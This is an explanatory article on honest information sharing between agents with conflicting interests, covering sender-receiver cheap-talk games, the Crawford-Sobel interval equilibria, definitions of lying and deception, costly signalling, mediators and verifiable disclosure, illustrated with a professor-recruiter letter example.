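# Honest information sharing between agents with conflicting interests

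## The problem when one agent sees and another acts

Researchers in game theory, economics and, more recently, machine learning study honest information sharing between agents with conflicting interests. The problem arises when one agent knows a fact, another has to act on it, and the two would like different actions. For example, a professor knows how able a student is and writes a letter to a recruiter who does not. The recruiter wants able employees, while the professor wants the student to get a job. The questions are how much the recruiter can learn from the letter and what the recruiter could do to learn more.

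The standard model is the sender-receiver game. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, traces it to Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that costless talk has very different effects between partners and between opponents. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the cases in between, where interests partly overlap, and most later theory starts from their model. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), who survey laboratory experiments on such games, list philosophy, linguistics, economics, political science and theoretical biology as fields where the model has been useful.

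### The game and its vocabulary

The game runs in a fixed order.

1. A random draw settles the state, meaning the fact that matters for the decision. Both agents know the odds of the draw.
2. The sender sees the state. The receiver does not.
3. The sender sends a message.
4. The receiver reads the message and chooses an action.
5. Each agent collects a payoff, which depends on the state and on the action.

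In this basic version the message does not appear in step 5, so it affects the payoffs only by changing what the receiver does. The sender has no other way to act on what it knows.

A stock example of the game is a professor writing a student's recommendation letter to a recruiter. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) both use it with the same numbers. One student in three is strong and the others are weak. The recruiter gets +1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody. The professor gets 1 if the student is hired, strong or weak, and 0 otherwise.

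Before reading a letter, the recruiter has a prior belief that the student is strong with probability 1/3. After reading it, the recruiter uses Bayes' rule to form a posterior belief, which depends on how often the professor writes such a letter for each kind of student. For example, if four of twelve students are strong, and the professor recommends all four and two of the eight weak ones, then four of the six recommended students are strong. A recommendation therefore raises the probability from 1/3 to 2/3. If the professor recommended everybody, the same letter would leave the belief at 1/3.

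If the recruiter believes a student is strong with probability q, hiring that student gives the recruiter an expected payoff of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is positive only when q is above one half. With no information, q is 1/3 and a hire would lose 1/3 on average, so the recruiter hires nobody and both agents get 0. If the professor instead reports every student's quality honestly and the recruiter believes the reports, the recruiter hires only the strong third of students, and each agent gets 1/3 on average.

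Both agents therefore do better with honest letters than with no letters. But if the recruiter believes every letter, the professor does even better by recommending every student, which raises the professor's payoff from 1/3 to 1 and lowers the recruiter's to −1/3. A recruiter who foresees this has no reason to believe the letters.

Game theorists call the choice that does best for an agent, given what the other agent does, a best response. The recruiter's best response to honest letters is to trust them, but a professor whose letters are trusted can do better by not being honest. An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for each agent, in which each rule is a best response to the other, so honest letters met with trust are not an equilibrium. For games with hidden information, Wolitzky also requires that after any message the sender sometimes sends, the receiver's belief follows from Bayes'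 rule and the sender's actual rule. In an equilibrium neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour, but the outcome need not be good for anyone.

Researchers who train artificial agents use different terms for the same game. An agent's observation is what it sees, and its reward is what it collects after an action. Its policy, which game theorists would call a strategy, is its rule for choosing actions or messages based on what it observes. In the version that Lin and colleagues define, the game repeats. The receiver may have its own partial view in addition to the message, its action moves the environment into a new state, and each agent tries to maximize its total reward over the whole run. The agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which they try things, see the rewards and adjust their policies. A player in game theory works out a best response, whereas a learner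 looks for one by trial and error while the other learner is also changing, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a pair of learners reaches an equilibrium, and which one.

### An adviser who always wants a little more

In the letter game the professor wants the same thing whatever the facts are. Many conflicts are milder. Think of an adviser who agrees that a bigger problem calls for a bigger budget, but who would always set the budget somewhat higher than the person who pays. Sobel and Crawford's best-known example has this shape. The state s is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees s, the receiver chooses an action a, and the payoffs are

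receiver: −(a − s)²

sender: −(a − s − b)²

The receiver wants the action to equal the state. The sender wants it to equal the state plus b, where b is the bias, a positive number that both agents know. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the action and that agent's target, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. With a bias of 0.1 and a state of 0.5, the receiver wants an action of 0.5 and the sender wants 0.6.

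A receiver with no information does best to choose the middle, 0.5, and loses 1/12 (about 0.083) on average, the variance of a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The sender loses 1/12 + b² on average. If the receiver learns the state exactly, it loses nothing and the sender loses only b². With a bias of b = 0.1, the sender's average loss falls from about 0.093 to 0.01.

So the biased adviser also strongly prefers a well-informed receiver. The adviser is tempted to exaggerate later, after seeing a particular state in which shading the report upwards could get a better action. Sobel (2019) concludes in *Lying and Deception in Games* that the ability to lie hurts both sides in this class of games, because the sender too would do better on average with a fully informed receiver than in any equilibrium that talk alone can reach. An adviser who could give up the power to exaggerate before seeing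 the state would do so, and much of the later theory is about ways to do this.

### Truthful, informative, credible, complete

"Honest" can mean several things, and people arguing about honest communication often switch from one meaning to another. A report is truthful if it states what the sender observed, taking the words in their accepted sense. It is informative if the receiver can learn about the state from it, whatever the words literally mean. It is complete if it includes everything the sender saw that bears on the decision. It is credible if the receiver has reason to believe it even after considering what the sender stands to gain. This requires that the sender would still want to send it knowing that the receiver will act on it.

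Sobel gives exact versions of some of these. Suppose a message is accepted to mean "the state is somewhere in this set". The message is true if the state is in the set and a lie if it isn't. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the actual state. These definitions don't depend on what the listener thinks. Philosophers mostly want more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition of lying is universally accepted, but the most widely accepted one requires the speaker to intend that someone else come to believe the statement.

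Suppose a sender always adds 0.1 to the true number, so that when the state is 0.37 the report is 0.47. Every report is false, but a receiver who knows the habit can subtract 0.1 and recover the state exactly, so the reports are fully informative. (This assumes that the sender may report numbers above 1. If the scale stops at 1, all states from 0.9 upwards produce the same report and the receiver can't tell them apart.) The sender is lying by Sobel's definition but probably not by the philosophers' definition, since a sender who expects the subtraction does not intend anyone to believe that the state is 0.47.

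Inflated letters of recommendation work in the same way when recruiters fully expect the inflation and discount it. Sobel calls them lies that do not deceive. He defines deception as sending a message that leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. A receiver who ignores all messages therefore cannot be deceived, as Eilat and Neeman (2023) also note.

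Whether the receiver can rely on subtracting 0.1 from each report depends on why the sender adds it. A badly set thermometer that reads a tenth too high will go on doing so, so the correction is safe. A biased adviser will adjust to the correction. If the receiver subtracts 0.1 from every report, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 does best to add 0.2, because the receiver then takes exactly the action the adviser wants. If the receiver catches on and subtracts 0.2, the adviser will add 0.3, and nothing stops this escalation when lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies what happens when senders are penalized more for bigger lies. Inflation can then settle at a level that the receiver expects and corrects for. This is awkward for a sender who wants to be literally truthful, because a receiver used to inflation will take a report of 0.37 to mean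 that the state is lower than 0.37.

Even a known falsehood can make a signal uninformative. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* imagines a predator that copies the mating flashes of its prey. Once both animals send the same flash, it is no longer evidence for a mate over a predator. The prey is no longer misled, but it learns nothing from the flash. The sender who adds 0.1, by contrast, sends a different message in every state, so its messages still carry information.

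A sender can also mislead by choosing which true things to say. Suppose the state is again 0.37 and the sender announces that it is above 0.2. A receiver who believes the statement without considering why the sender chose it treats every value from 0.2 to 1 as equally likely and chooses 0.6. With no message, the receiver would have chosen 0.5, which is closer to 0.37, so the true statement made the decision worse. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements paltering. In Sobel's terms, the message is deceptive whenever the sender could have named the exact number and been believed.

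How much the receiver learns from such a sender depends on how the sender chooses what to say. If the sender says "above 0.2" whenever that is true, the receiver's inference is right on average, though it is inaccurate when the state is 0.37. If the sender always names a floor exactly 0.17 below the state, a receiver who knows this can work out the state every time. Talk alone does not keep the sender from making false statements, so the receiver should trust that the sentence is literally true only if something else does, such as a law or a document that anybody can inspect.

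A sentence is informative only given the sender's whole rule for choosing what to say and the receiver's knowledge of that rule. In training runs by Lin and colleagues, a professor and a recruiter both learned to play the letter game with two signals, 0 and 1. The signals had no meaning at the start, so it makes no sense to ask whether they were truthful. In some runs 1 came to stand for a strong student and in others 0 did, and the recruiter learned to read its own professor's code either way.

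A receiver who only wants to act well needs reports that stay informative even after the sender has thought about how to exploit them, so credibility is the hard part. Literal truth matters less for the decision itself, though it makes reports easier to use and check.

### What would have to change

Wolitzky lists the features that make plain talk so weak, and each suggests a way to make an informative report the sender's best choice. The receiver cannot promise in advance how it will respond to messages, the sender cannot promise in advance how its messages will depend on the state, and any message can be sent in any state, so no message proves anything. Changing any one of these makes more possible, at least in theory. Other remedies are to attach payments to reports or to compare one sender's report with another's. Every remedy requires some power that the agents may not have, so for each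 one it matters what the receiver must be able to commit to, pay for or check, and what happens if it can't.

Training the agents together seems to offer another way out. Lin and colleagues use centralised training, in which one agent's learning may draw on what the others see and do. In their method, the sender's learning process runs through the receiver's policy. They concede that such access to an opponent might sound counterintuitive, but argue that a simulation makes all the data available anyway, that the receiver in training can be a stand-in, and that the access ends when training does. Sreenivas and Larson let their sender know the receiver's rewards and compute the receiver's ideal behaviour, which they call a strong assumption. This access need not be a problem if one developer owns both agents. But a recruiter and a professor with separate employers, or two companies' software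 agents negotiating a price, would first have to agree to give each other this access, and an agent with something to hide has the same reasons to refuse as it had to distort its reports.

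## Cheap talk between a biased sender and a receiver

Cheap talk is communication that carries no direct penalty, binds nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) used this definition for firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) applied it to private information as well. The three conditions rule out a penalty for lying, a promise made in advance and a way to check the message, any of which might have kept the sender honest.

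Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk can be informative, because a badly informed receiver may choose an action that hurts the sender too. In their example, a firm can give Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows her ability. If she would find the demanding job overwhelming with low ability and the undemanding job boring with high ability, she tells the firm the truth and the firm believes her. If instead the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability even if she lacked it, so her claim is no evidence of her ability.

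The professor is in the position of the second Sally. If some letters led to a hire more often than others, the professor would send the most effective one for every student. So in equilibrium, all the letters the professor sends must lead to a hire equally often. But the recruiter's beliefs after the letters must average to the prior of 1/3, so at least one letter leaves the belief at 1/3 or lower. The recruiter never hires on that letter, and therefore never hires on any of them. The letters could still carry some information, say by raising the belief to 0.45 for some students and lowering it to 0.2 for others, but it would not change any decision.

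### How a biased adviser can still be believed

Unlike the professor, the adviser with bias b wants a higher action when the state is higher. An adviser who sees a low state doesn't want the highest action, so there is a limit to how far it wants to exaggerate. Sobel and Crawford derive their result from how the receiver can use that limit.

**Full revelation fails.** An adviser inflates any number that the receiver believes, and inflates it further if the receiver corrects for this. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument assumes that messages have precise meanings. If the receiver chooses among only a few widely spaced actions, the next action up may be higher than even the adviser wants, so the adviser has no reason to exaggerate.

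(The failure also depends on the state varying continuously. Wolitzky gives an example with only four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. There the smallest possible exaggeration is a whole quarter, so an adviser with a bias of 1/8 or less would report honestly.)

**The sender reports an interval.** Between any two actions that the receiver sometimes takes in equilibrium, the sender prefers the one closer to s + b. That is the lower action when the state is below some boundary and the higher action when it is above, so the states leading to each action form an unbroken interval. In effect, the sender tells the receiver only which interval the state is in. All states are equally likely, so the receiver's best response is the midpoint of that interval. Any two of these actions must be at least 2b apart, because the boundary state lies b below the point halfway between them, and the lower action, as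 an average of states below the boundary, can't lie above it. Only finitely many such actions fit between 0 and 1.

**Each interval is 4b longer than the one before.** Let one interval run from x to y and the next from y to z. A sender who sees exactly y must be indifferent between the two messages. If it strictly preferred one of them, senders on the other side of the boundary but very close to it would prefer that one too, and would switch. Indifference means that the sender's target, y + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

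y + b = ½ × [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

**The intervals have to fit.** If the first has length L, then N intervals have lengths L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

N × L + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this is

−½ + ½ × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

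Two intervals are possible only if 4b < 1. If b is 1/4 or more, there can be only one interval, which covers everything, so the receiver learns nothing.

### Two intervals, and seven

When b = 0.12, the formula gives 1.6, which rounds up to 2 intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second has length 0.74. The sender says "low" for states below 0.26 and "high" for the rest, and the receiver chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high".

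An adviser who sees 0.2 wants an action of 0.32. Reporting "low" leads to an action of 0.13, which is 0.19 too low, and reporting "high" leads to 0.63, which is 0.31 too high, so the adviser reports "low". An adviser who sees 0.26 wants 0.38, and either report leads to an action 0.25 away from that.

The receiver's average loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12, here (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. With no information it is 0.083, so one message from an adviser with a known bias removes more than half of the loss. The receiver's expected loss is much smaller after "low" (about 0.006) than after "high" (about 0.046).

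*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists the largest number of intervals for four values of the bias. The lengths and losses follow from the formulas above.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Their lengths | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 rising to 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.026 |
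| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

With a bias of one hundredth of the scale (b = 0.01), the boundaries fall at about 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51 and 0.74. This division removes 96% of the loss, but the top message still covers more than a quarter of all states. The high messages have to be vague because the adviser is always tempted to report a higher state, and vagueness makes the step up too large to be worth taking.

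These reports are truthful if "low" means "below 0.26", but they are far from complete because the sender cannot credibly convey the exact number.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a much wider class of preferences than the quadratic ones used here, provided that both agents' ideal actions rise with the state and the sender's always differs from the receiver's. Under further assumptions, they also showed that the receiver does better as the two agents' preferences become more similar. Their existence proof had a flaw that went uncorrected for almost forty years. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, gave a counterexample to some of the proof's statements and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

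### Babbling and the choice of equilibrium

The formula gives the most that talk can achieve, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the agents will achieve it. With b = 0.01 there are seven equilibria, one for each number of intervals from one to seven. The equilibrium with a single interval is called babbling. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a babbling equilibrium as one in which the sender's behaviour doesn't depend on what it knows and the receiver's doesn't depend on what it hears. Neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, because the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver would ignore them even if they did. Babbling is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, including games in which the two agents want exactly the same thing.

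Crawford and Sobel expect better than babbling because both agents, if asked before the sender sees the state, would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals. With b = 0.12, moving from babbling to two intervals cuts the receiver's average loss from 0.083 to 0.035 and the sender's from 0.098 to 0.050. This is a good argument if the agents settle on a language in advance, but a weaker one once the sender has seen the state. At a state of 0.3, the sender wants an action of 0.42, and would rather have the receiver ignore all messages and choose 0.5 than hear "high" and choose 0.63.

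Farrell and Rabin argue instead that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In their view, a listener who treats "my ability is high" as uninformative when the speaker has no reason to lie is misunderstanding English for no reason. But they reject the general rule that agents will share as much information as incentives allow. In one of their games, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The firm can hire her for either task, or as a well-paid manager who picks the task herself. If she tells the firm which task is right, it hires her for that task at lower pay, so she would rather keep quiet. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the right task, but it requires the firm to interpret "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks.

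Wolitzky describes a more exact test, which Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008. An adviser who is biased upwards has no obvious motive to pretend that the state is 0, so the receiver should believe one who says it is. An equilibrium passes the test if an adviser who sees 0 would not gain by revealing it. With b = 0.12, that adviser wants an action of 0.12. Babbling leads to an action of 0.5 and revealing the state would lead to 0, which is closer, so babbling fails. The equilibrium with two intervals leads to 0.13, which is closer still, so it passes. In the uniform-quadratic example, only the equilibrium with the most intervals ever passes.

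Several other arguments support the same conclusion. Chen, Kartik and Sobel showed that the test holds automatically if higher states lead to higher messages and higher messages to higher actions, and either lying very slightly reduces the sender's payoff or there is a tiny chance that the sender is simply honest and the receiver gullible. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds a second channel on which misreporting reduces the sender's payoff, then lets that reduction shrink towards zero. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, require both agents to use strategies that respect the order of states and messages. Under a standard technical condition, repeatedly discarding dominated strategies then leaves one equilibrium, which is informative when informative talk is possible. Agents who keep adjusting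 to each other's last move also reach it. However, in simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, learning algorithms settled on the second most informative equilibrium at some levels of bias, which is a reason for some caution.

The case for the most informative equilibrium is fairly strong in this one model, but much of it depends on the agents already agreeing which messages count as "higher", or on words that had a meaning before the game began. Agents that start with arbitrary symbols have no such agreement or prior meanings, so babbling is a more serious possibility for them.

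### When the receiver doesn't know the bias

The analysis so far assumes that the receiver knows b exactly. Morgan and Stocken extended the model in 2003 to a receiver who is unsure how far the sender's preferences diverge from its own. A small example shows why this uncertainty matters even when the sender has no bias.

Suppose half of all advisers are unbiased and half have a bias of 0.1, and the receiver can't tell them apart. If the receiver believed every report, the unbiased advisers would report the truth and the biased ones would add 0.1. A report of 0.5 would then come equally often from an unbiased adviser who saw 0.5 and a biased one who saw 0.4, so a sensible receiver would choose 0.45. That action is too low for the unbiased adviser who saw 0.5, who now has to report 0.55 to get the right one. The biased adviser adds more in turn, and the escalation starts again. An unbiased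 adviser therefore can't communicate precisely, because the receiver knows it might be biased. It would benefit from proving that it is unbiased, but it can't do so by talking, since every biased adviser would make the same claim.

Wolitzky notes that a sender who speaks publicly to two receivers may be credible if it is biased upwards relative to one and downwards relative to the other. If the two biases are equal and opposite and the sender cares equally about both receivers, exaggeration loses as much with one as it gains with the other, and the sender does best to tell both the exact state. If it spoke to each receiver privately, it would mislead both.

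### More than one thing to talk about

The model represents the state and the action each as a single number, so the sender and receiver can communicate only about the dimension on which their interests conflict. With two or more dimensions, they can often find some aspect of the state on which their interests don't conflict.

Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale. To the buyer, each good and keeping the money are each worth somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A buyer who knows nothing expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys two-thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, although it would lie about how good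 they are.

The same method works for the recommendation letter. Suppose the professor has two students, each strong with probability 1/3 independently of the other, and the recruiter has one vacancy. The professor names the better student, or flips a coin if they are equal. The named student is weak only if both are, which happens with probability 4/9. The named student is therefore strong with probability 5/9, which is above one half, so the recruiter hires. The recruiter gains 1/9 on average and the professor gets a hire every time, whereas neither the recruiter nor the professor gained anything from separate letters about each student. The ranking is credible, unlike praise, because the professor doesn't care which of the two students gets the job.

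Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that this holds very generally. Some informative equilibrium exists if the state has at least two dimensions, the receiver's best action is its average estimate of the state, and the sender's preferences over actions are continuous and don't depend on the state. But the sender does better by staying silent if it prefers the middling action of an uninformed receiver to any of the more extreme actions that talk would bring about.

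Wolitzky raises the possibility that these equilibria are fragile, because they require the sender to be exactly indifferent between its messages. If the professor likes one student even slightly better, for reasons the recruiter can't see, the professor will name that student, and the ranking will reflect favouritism instead of ability. In 2024, Wolitzky thought it was unclear how much information a sender with small private preferences can still convey, and that the question would make a good research topic.

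### Conversation, noise and mediators

Krishna and Morgan (2018), in their survey *Cheap Talk*, list three ways for a receiver to get more out of a biased expert: talk for longer, ask more experts, or write a contract. Only the first relies solely on talk between the original two agents. It is surprising that longer talk helps, because the receiver has no information to give the sender, but the receiver can contribute randomness.

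Krishna and Morgan's own scheme from 2004, which Wolitzky works through for b = 0.1, goes like this.

1. The sender says whether the state is above or below 0.2. If it is below, the receiver chooses 0.1 and the conversation is over.
2. If it is above, the two agents hold a lottery that succeeds with probability 5/9.
3. If the lottery succeeds, the sender also says whether the state is above or below 0.4, and the receiver chooses 0.7 or 0.3. If it fails, the receiver chooses 0.6.

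Suppose a sender sees 0.2 and wants an action of 0.3. Saying "below" leads to an action of 0.1 for certain, a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to either 0.3, with no loss, or 0.6, with a loss of 0.09. Since 0.6 has probability 4/9, the expected loss is also 0.04, and the sender is indifferent, as a sender at the boundary must be. Without the lottery's risk of producing 0.6, this sender would always say "above" and the scheme would fail.

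The agents can run the lottery themselves. They each name a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, add the two numbers, and keep the last two digits. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't influence the result. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, worked out what conversations of any length can achieve in two-person games where one side is better informed, and showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message.

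For b = 0.1 the gain is small. The best single message splits the states at 0.3 and leaves the receiver with an average loss of 0.0308, which the conversation lowers to 0.0300. The conversation also works only if the agents babble after a failed lottery, meaning that the receiver ignores the sender. But the sender could still usefully say at that point whether the state is above 0.4, and on average both agents would be better off if it did. If agents always find the most informative equilibrium, there is therefore reason to doubt that they could carry out this scheme.

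Conversation makes more difference when the bias is larger. Krishna and Morgan found another scheme that beats the best single message for biases between 1/8 and about 0.354, including biases above 1/4, where a single message conveys nothing. As far as Wolitzky knew in 2024, it was an open question whether conversation can convey anything when the bias is above 0.354.

Noise in the channel can replace the lottery. Blume, Board and Kawamura showed in 2008 that the receiver may learn more if the sender's message sometimes gets lost. In 2009, Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani looked for the best possible mediator, a trusted third party that hears the sender and passes on a recommendation by a fixed rule. Their solution, as Wolitzky presents it, is a mediator that sometimes gives the low recommendation when the sender has reported a high state.

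When b = 1/4, the sender tells the mediator whether the state is above or below 1/6. If it is below, the mediator recommends an action of 0.25. If it is above, the mediator recommends about 0.58 nine times in ten and 0.25 otherwise. The receiver sees only the recommendation. If the mediator never gave the low recommendation for a high state, the receiver would take it to mean a state of about 0.08 and act on that, which is too low to keep the sender honest. Mixing in a few high states raises the receiver's best response to 0.25, which is close enough to what a sender with a low state wants that it reports honestly. The receiver's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.0625, and the sender gains by the same amount.

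For biases below 1/8, a mediator can do no better than Krishna and Morgan's two-round conversation. Above 1/8, it does better than any conversation, and it can convey some information for every bias below 1/2. But both agents must trust the mediator to follow its rule, including the errors the rule requires, and to hide the sender's report from the receiver. If the receiver learned that the report was "above", it would no longer choose 0.25, and a sender who expected this would stop reporting honestly.

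## Costly signals and evidence that can be checked

The professor's praise is worthless as cheap talk, but it becomes more believable if false praise burdens the professor more than true praise, or if the letter comes with evidence the recruiter can check before hiring anybody. Economists study these remedies as costly signalling and the disclosure of evidence.

### A cost that depends on the truth

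Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could learn about workers' ability from their education, even if education taught nothing useful. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer pays each worker their expected output. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, but costs the more productive workers only y/2.

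Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't reach it if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones will if y*/2 is below 1. So for any y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer is right to treat it as a sign of productivity.

The letter works the same way. Suppose a recommendation lowers the professor's payoff by c if the student is strong and by d if the student is weak, while a hire still adds 1. If the recruiter hires everyone who is recommended, the professor will recommend strong students as long as c is at most 1 and refuse weak ones as long as d is at least 1. When both conditions hold, all the strong students and none of the weak ones get recommendations. False praise might lower the payoff more because it troubles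 the professor's conscience, requires effort to invent convincing details, or risks a later penalty.

If c equals d, a recommendation proves nothing about the student's ability, because the professor recommends everybody when the common cost is below 1 and nobody when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the professor is indifferent and might recommend only the strong students, but has no reason to. A letter that takes a day to write is therefore no evidence of ability if it would take a day for any student.

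Spence notes that a difference in cost is necessary but not sufficient. With c = 0.4 and d = 0.8, a professor whose letters always led to a hire would recommend everyone. In one equilibrium, the professor recommends all the strong students and half of the weak ones, and the recruiter hires four out of five of those recommended. A recommendation then raises the recruiter's belief that a student is strong from 1/3 to 1/2, so the recruiter gains nothing on average.

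Signalling also uses up part of the information's value. With c = 0.4 and d = 1.2, the professor makes 0.6 on each strong student, or 0.2 on average, compared with 1/3 if the recruiter believed honest letters. The professor never incurs d, so the best arrangement would make true praise free and false praise very costly. In Spence's example, the waste can exceed the benefit. If half the workers are of each kind, an employer with no information pays everybody 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones keep 2 − y*/2, which is less than 1.5, so all of them would be better off without the signal.

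Any y* between 1 and 2 gives such an equilibrium. A higher y* makes the signal more costly without sorting workers any better. Babbling is also still possible. In the letter game with c = 0.4 and d = 1.2, the recruiter might ignore every recommendation. The professor then writes none, and the recruiter never finds out what they would have meant.

The intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987, rules this out. Under it, the receiver of an unexpected message considers who could possibly gain by sending it. Recommending a weak student lowers the professor's payoff by 1.2, which is more than even a certain hire would add. A recruiter who unexpectedly gets a recommendation should therefore conclude that the student is strong, which gives the professor a reason to write one. In Spence's example, only y* = 1 survives, the lowest level that separates the workers. The argument requires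 the recruiter to know roughly how much the professor loses by giving false praise.

### Burning money

In the letter game, a signal that costs the professor the same for every student proves nothing about the student, because the professor values a hire equally whatever the student is like. The adviser with bias b, by contrast, gains more from a high action when the state is high. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 2000 that such an adviser can therefore convey information by burning money, meaning publicly destroying some of its own wealth, even though burning a given sum costs it the same in every state.

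In the uniform-quadratic example, the adviser can back up a claim that the state is r by burning 2b × r. If it overstates the state by x, its loss from the action changes from b² to (x − b)², a saving of 2bx − x². But it also burns an extra 2bx, so it ends up worse off by x² and does best to report the exact state.

The receiver learns the exact state, but the adviser burns an average of b. With b = 0.1, the adviser's average loss is 0.11, compared with 0.093 under babbling. It still can't refuse to burn money, because the receiver would then take the state to be 0.

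People seem reluctant to burn money as a signal. In a laboratory experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders could send free messages, burn money or do both, and they preferred free messages. Senders with high states started burning money only when interests diverged further and communication through free messages tended to break down. Kartik's model, in which lying itself makes the sender worse off, fitted the data best.

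### Inflated reports that the receiver can still read

Such a cost may come from the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying. Suppose overstating the state by e lowers the adviser's payoff by k × e², so bigger lies are disproportionately worse for the adviser. A receiver who expects the adviser to overstate by e subtracts e. If the adviser adds a tiny amount x to the lie, it gains about 2bx from the higher action and loses about 2kex from the bigger lie. The escalation stops at e = b/k, where the gain and loss are equal.

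With b = 0.1 and k = 1, the adviser adds about 0.1 to most numbers and the receiver subtracts it. At the lowest states the adviser adds less, and at 0 it adds nothing. The scale ends at 1, so the adviser eventually runs out of higher claims. By Kartik's conditions, it claims 1 for every state above about 0.86, and the receiver responds with an action of 0.93.

The receiver's average loss is only about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 for the best single cheap-talk message at this bias. The adviser's average loss, including the loss from lying, is about 0.019, compared with 0.041. This is much better than burning money because the adviser tells only small lies, which add little to its loss.

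Kartik proves that on a bounded scale, some of the highest states always share the top claim, however high the cost of lying. As this cost falls, more states share that claim, until the adviser's claims are extremely inflated and convey no more than cheap talk. As it rises, reports approach the literal truth. A chance that the receiver is gullible works like a cost of lying, because a receiver who believes a large exaggeration may choose a higher action than the adviser wants. In every version, the receiver has to know how strong the cost is, for the same reason it has to know the adviser's bias in cheap talk.

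### How silence gives the sender away

Suppose the sender can't lie, because anyone can check what it says, but can still keep quiet or be vague. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. If all numbers are equally likely, the argument goes as follows.

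1. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect 50 apples. Sellers with 51 or more would do better to state the number.
2. Silence would then mean 0 to 50 apples, or 25 on average, so sellers with 26 or more would speak up.
3. Silence would then mean 0 to 25 apples, so sellers with 13 or more would speak up.
4. This continues until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain from speaking, and buyers take silence to mean that the box is empty.

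Vague statements unravel in the same way. If a seller says "at least six apples", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. He can always prove all the facts, so he never leaves a buyer with an estimate lower than they support. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high, and every estimate must be right.

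The professor could prove which students are strong with a graded exam that the recruiter can inspect. The professor shows it for every strong student, the recruiter treats its absence as a sign of weakness, and each gets 1/3 on average without a costly signal. A biased adviser who can prove the state will also reveal it. If several states led to silence, the receiver would respond to silence with their average, and an adviser in one of the higher states would do better to prove it. The receiver therefore learns the exact state even when b is 1/4 or more, where a single cheap-talk message conveys nothing.

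### Where unravelling stops

Unravelling requires the receiver to know that the sender has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news whose release would not hurt the business. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it.

This matters more than one might expect. Let q be the probability that the apple seller doesn't know the number, and measure the contents as a fraction t of a full box. An informed seller keeps quiet below the cutoff t at which speaking and silence bring the same price, so t must equal the average contents of all the boxes whose sellers say nothing:

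t = [q/2 + (1 − q) × t²/2] / [q + (1 − q) × t]

The solution is t = √q / (1 + √q). If one seller in ten is ignorant, informed sellers hide any count below about 24 apples. Even if only one in a hundred is ignorant, they hide any count below about 9. Honest senders who have no evidence also suffer. For example, a recruiter who expects an exam result will turn down strong students who never sat the exam.

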